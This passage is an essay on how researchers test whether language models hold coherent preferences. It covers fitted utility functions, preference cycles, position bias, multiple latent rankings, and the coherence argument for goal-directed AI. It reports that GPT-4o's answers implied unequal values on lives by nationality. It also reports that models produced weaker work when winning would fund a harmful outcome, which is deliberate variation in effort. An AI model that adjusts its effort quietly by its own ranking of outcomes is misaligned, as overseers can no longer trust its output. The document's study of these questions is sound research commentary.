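
They then fitted a utility function to the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a certain value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1/2, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

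Fitted utilities matched the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. If a model chose between every pair of outcomes by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form preference cycles. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the expected utility of their prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

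Coherence does not make a set of values good. The researchers calculated from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the model would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A ranking like this can satisfy every axiom, so a critic who finds it appalling needs a moral argument against it.

Later studies have mostly found few cycles too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 (70B) a perfect transitivity score of 1.000, and the lowest score was 0.957, for Qwen 3 (8B). It also found that every open-weight model it tested except Gemma 4 tended to choose the first option on the menu.

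That bias can produce cycles by itself. A model that always picks the first option will choose A over B, B over C and C over A if we list the pairs in those orders. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured cycles in 20 models and found fewer in more capable ones. When the models chose between Quora questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. Without the models that had a strong position bias, it was −0.60 among 14 models, and the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could easily be chance. For work tasks from the GDPval benchmark, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25, which could also be chance. More capable models may therefore look more coherent partly because the order of the options affects them less.

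### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked whether the remaining inconsistencies are just noise around a single ranking. They tested DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compared every pair within sets of fifty jokes, fifty people in moral dilemmas, fifty cities and fifty radioactive isotopes. In the dilemmas, the model chose which of two people a runaway car should hit.

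If a model has one ranking and the same amount of noise affects every item, its choices should meet a fairly strict condition. Whenever it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this condition more often than the noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

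This doesn't refute the utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because those allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A always has utility 1.1 and B always has utility 1, while C averages 0 but varies so much that A beats it only 70 per cent of the time. Since A beats B every time, this breaks the strict condition, even though the averages form a single ranking. A cycle of majority choices is harder to explain, because with noise of this kind the item with the higher average should always win more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

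Like Regenwetter, they explain such cases by supposing that a model switches between several transitive rankings. They call this a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that it may come from training on text by millions of people who disagree. They measure it with an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking explains everything and 2 if two rankings have equal weight. On the moral dilemmas, this number was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B. For choices pooled from many people, it was 2.57.

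The explanation is attractive for moral questions, but the results on factual questions cast some doubt on it. Cities have only one true order by population, yet explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about them took the equivalent of 4.86 rankings. These rankings more likely reflect different ways of getting the answer wrong than different sets of values. When the researchers tested the method on artificial data, it also recovered five rankings less reliably than four or fewer.

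How coherent a model looks depends on the standard too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a weaker standard, which requires a model's choices to match a single ranking at least half the time for every pair, and a stricter one, which raises the threshold to 90 per cent. A model that followed its ranking 60 per cent of the time for every pair would meet only the weaker standard.

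Credences allow a similar check, because the axioms of probability imply that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. If a model gives these four probabilities as 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the sum is −0.1, and a bookmaker could profit from the difference. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found in 2024 that language models often break such equations, and that their errors show patterns like those in human judgements.

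### What a forced choice can show

Forced choices can show that a model's answers follow a stable order, but not that the order is one of preference. Gemma 4 31B ranked cities by population in a single consistent order, but nobody would conclude that it prefers Chicago to Boston. A model asked which state of the world it prefers might likewise give the answer people usually give, or the one it has learned that a helpful assistant would give. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, which is evidence that the model computes the ranking in some consistent way, but weaker evidence that it wants anything.

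The method also hides gaps in an agent's preferences. A trader who couldn't compare a Fabergé egg with her wedding album would still have to answer "A" or "B". If she chose each half the time, the fitted utility function would treat the two as equally good. To tell whether she was indifferent or unable to compare them, we would have to ask again with a dollar added to the egg, which should break a tie but might not close a gap. Mazeika and colleagues take a model's growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but someone forced to answer might become decisive just by adopting a rule for answering.

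Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the rankings affect anything else a model does in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They used DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The models first made forced choices between outcomes, such as saving a given number of lives in one country or in another. Utility functions fitted to some of these choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the others.

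Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the two entries without being told which version each came from.

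| What changed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a special effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The appeal to effort made a large difference, so the models could have done better work and the judges would have noticed. The models also did worse work when winning would have paid for something harmful, so they took some account of consequences.

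The experiment undermines the inference from a coherent ranking to a goal that the model works towards. It may not show that the models lacked preferences. A conscientious translator would also do her best whichever charity stood to gain, even if she preferred one, and the models may not have believed in the sponsor. The result still matters to a critic, because a money pump assumes that the agent will give something up to get what it prefers. If a model's answers form a cycle but don't affect what it does, the answers are inconsistent but the model loses nothing as a result.

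### Whether incoherence costs anything

We can't tell from these measurements how much incoherence harms an agent. To find out whether the jays' choices harmed them, we would have to compare how much they ate and how long they lived with the same figures for jays following a consistent rule in the same forest. A consistent rule might be worse. For example, a jay that always preferred fewer raisins from a deeper tube would have transitive preferences but go hungry.

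Intransitive choice can be the best policy. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal that maximises its chances of surviving and reproducing may choose intransitively, because an option it doesn't take now may still be available later if things go badly. For example, a risky source of food can be worth trying when a safe one is also present. We could restore transitivity by including the future in the description of each option, but an experimenter who counts only raisins and centimetres will wrongly conclude that the animal is choosing badly.

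There is also very little evidence that people who violate coherence conditions end up worse off, according to a 2016 review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig. This may be partly because researchers seldom measure such harm. Still, the lack of evidence is a reason not to assume that someone who fails a laboratory test of transitivity is losing money outside the laboratory.

Those who expect coherence to spread usually appeal to selection. The argument works best in financial markets, where a trader who misprices an option loses money at once and those who keep doing so go out of business. For the same reason, we would expect animals not to spend their days circling between three feeding places. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding good results, and a system that wasted steps going in a loop would score badly. Some writers use this to answer the triviality objection.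 They accept that a utility function could reward going in circles, but argue that such training would soon remove it.

Shah accepts that training or economic pressure may well produce systems that pursue goals, but he argues that this would follow from how people build the systems, not from any theorem about coherence. He is right, though this leaves open how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. If a system tends to resolve conflicts among its preferences when they cause it losses, it may move towards consistent goals over time, even though a twitching robot remains possible.

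The pressure can act only where conflicts lower the reward. A model rewarded for working software will learn not to keep undoing its own changes. That reward doesn't train it to make its statements about athletes, executives and old women consistent, because nothing in its training depends on them.
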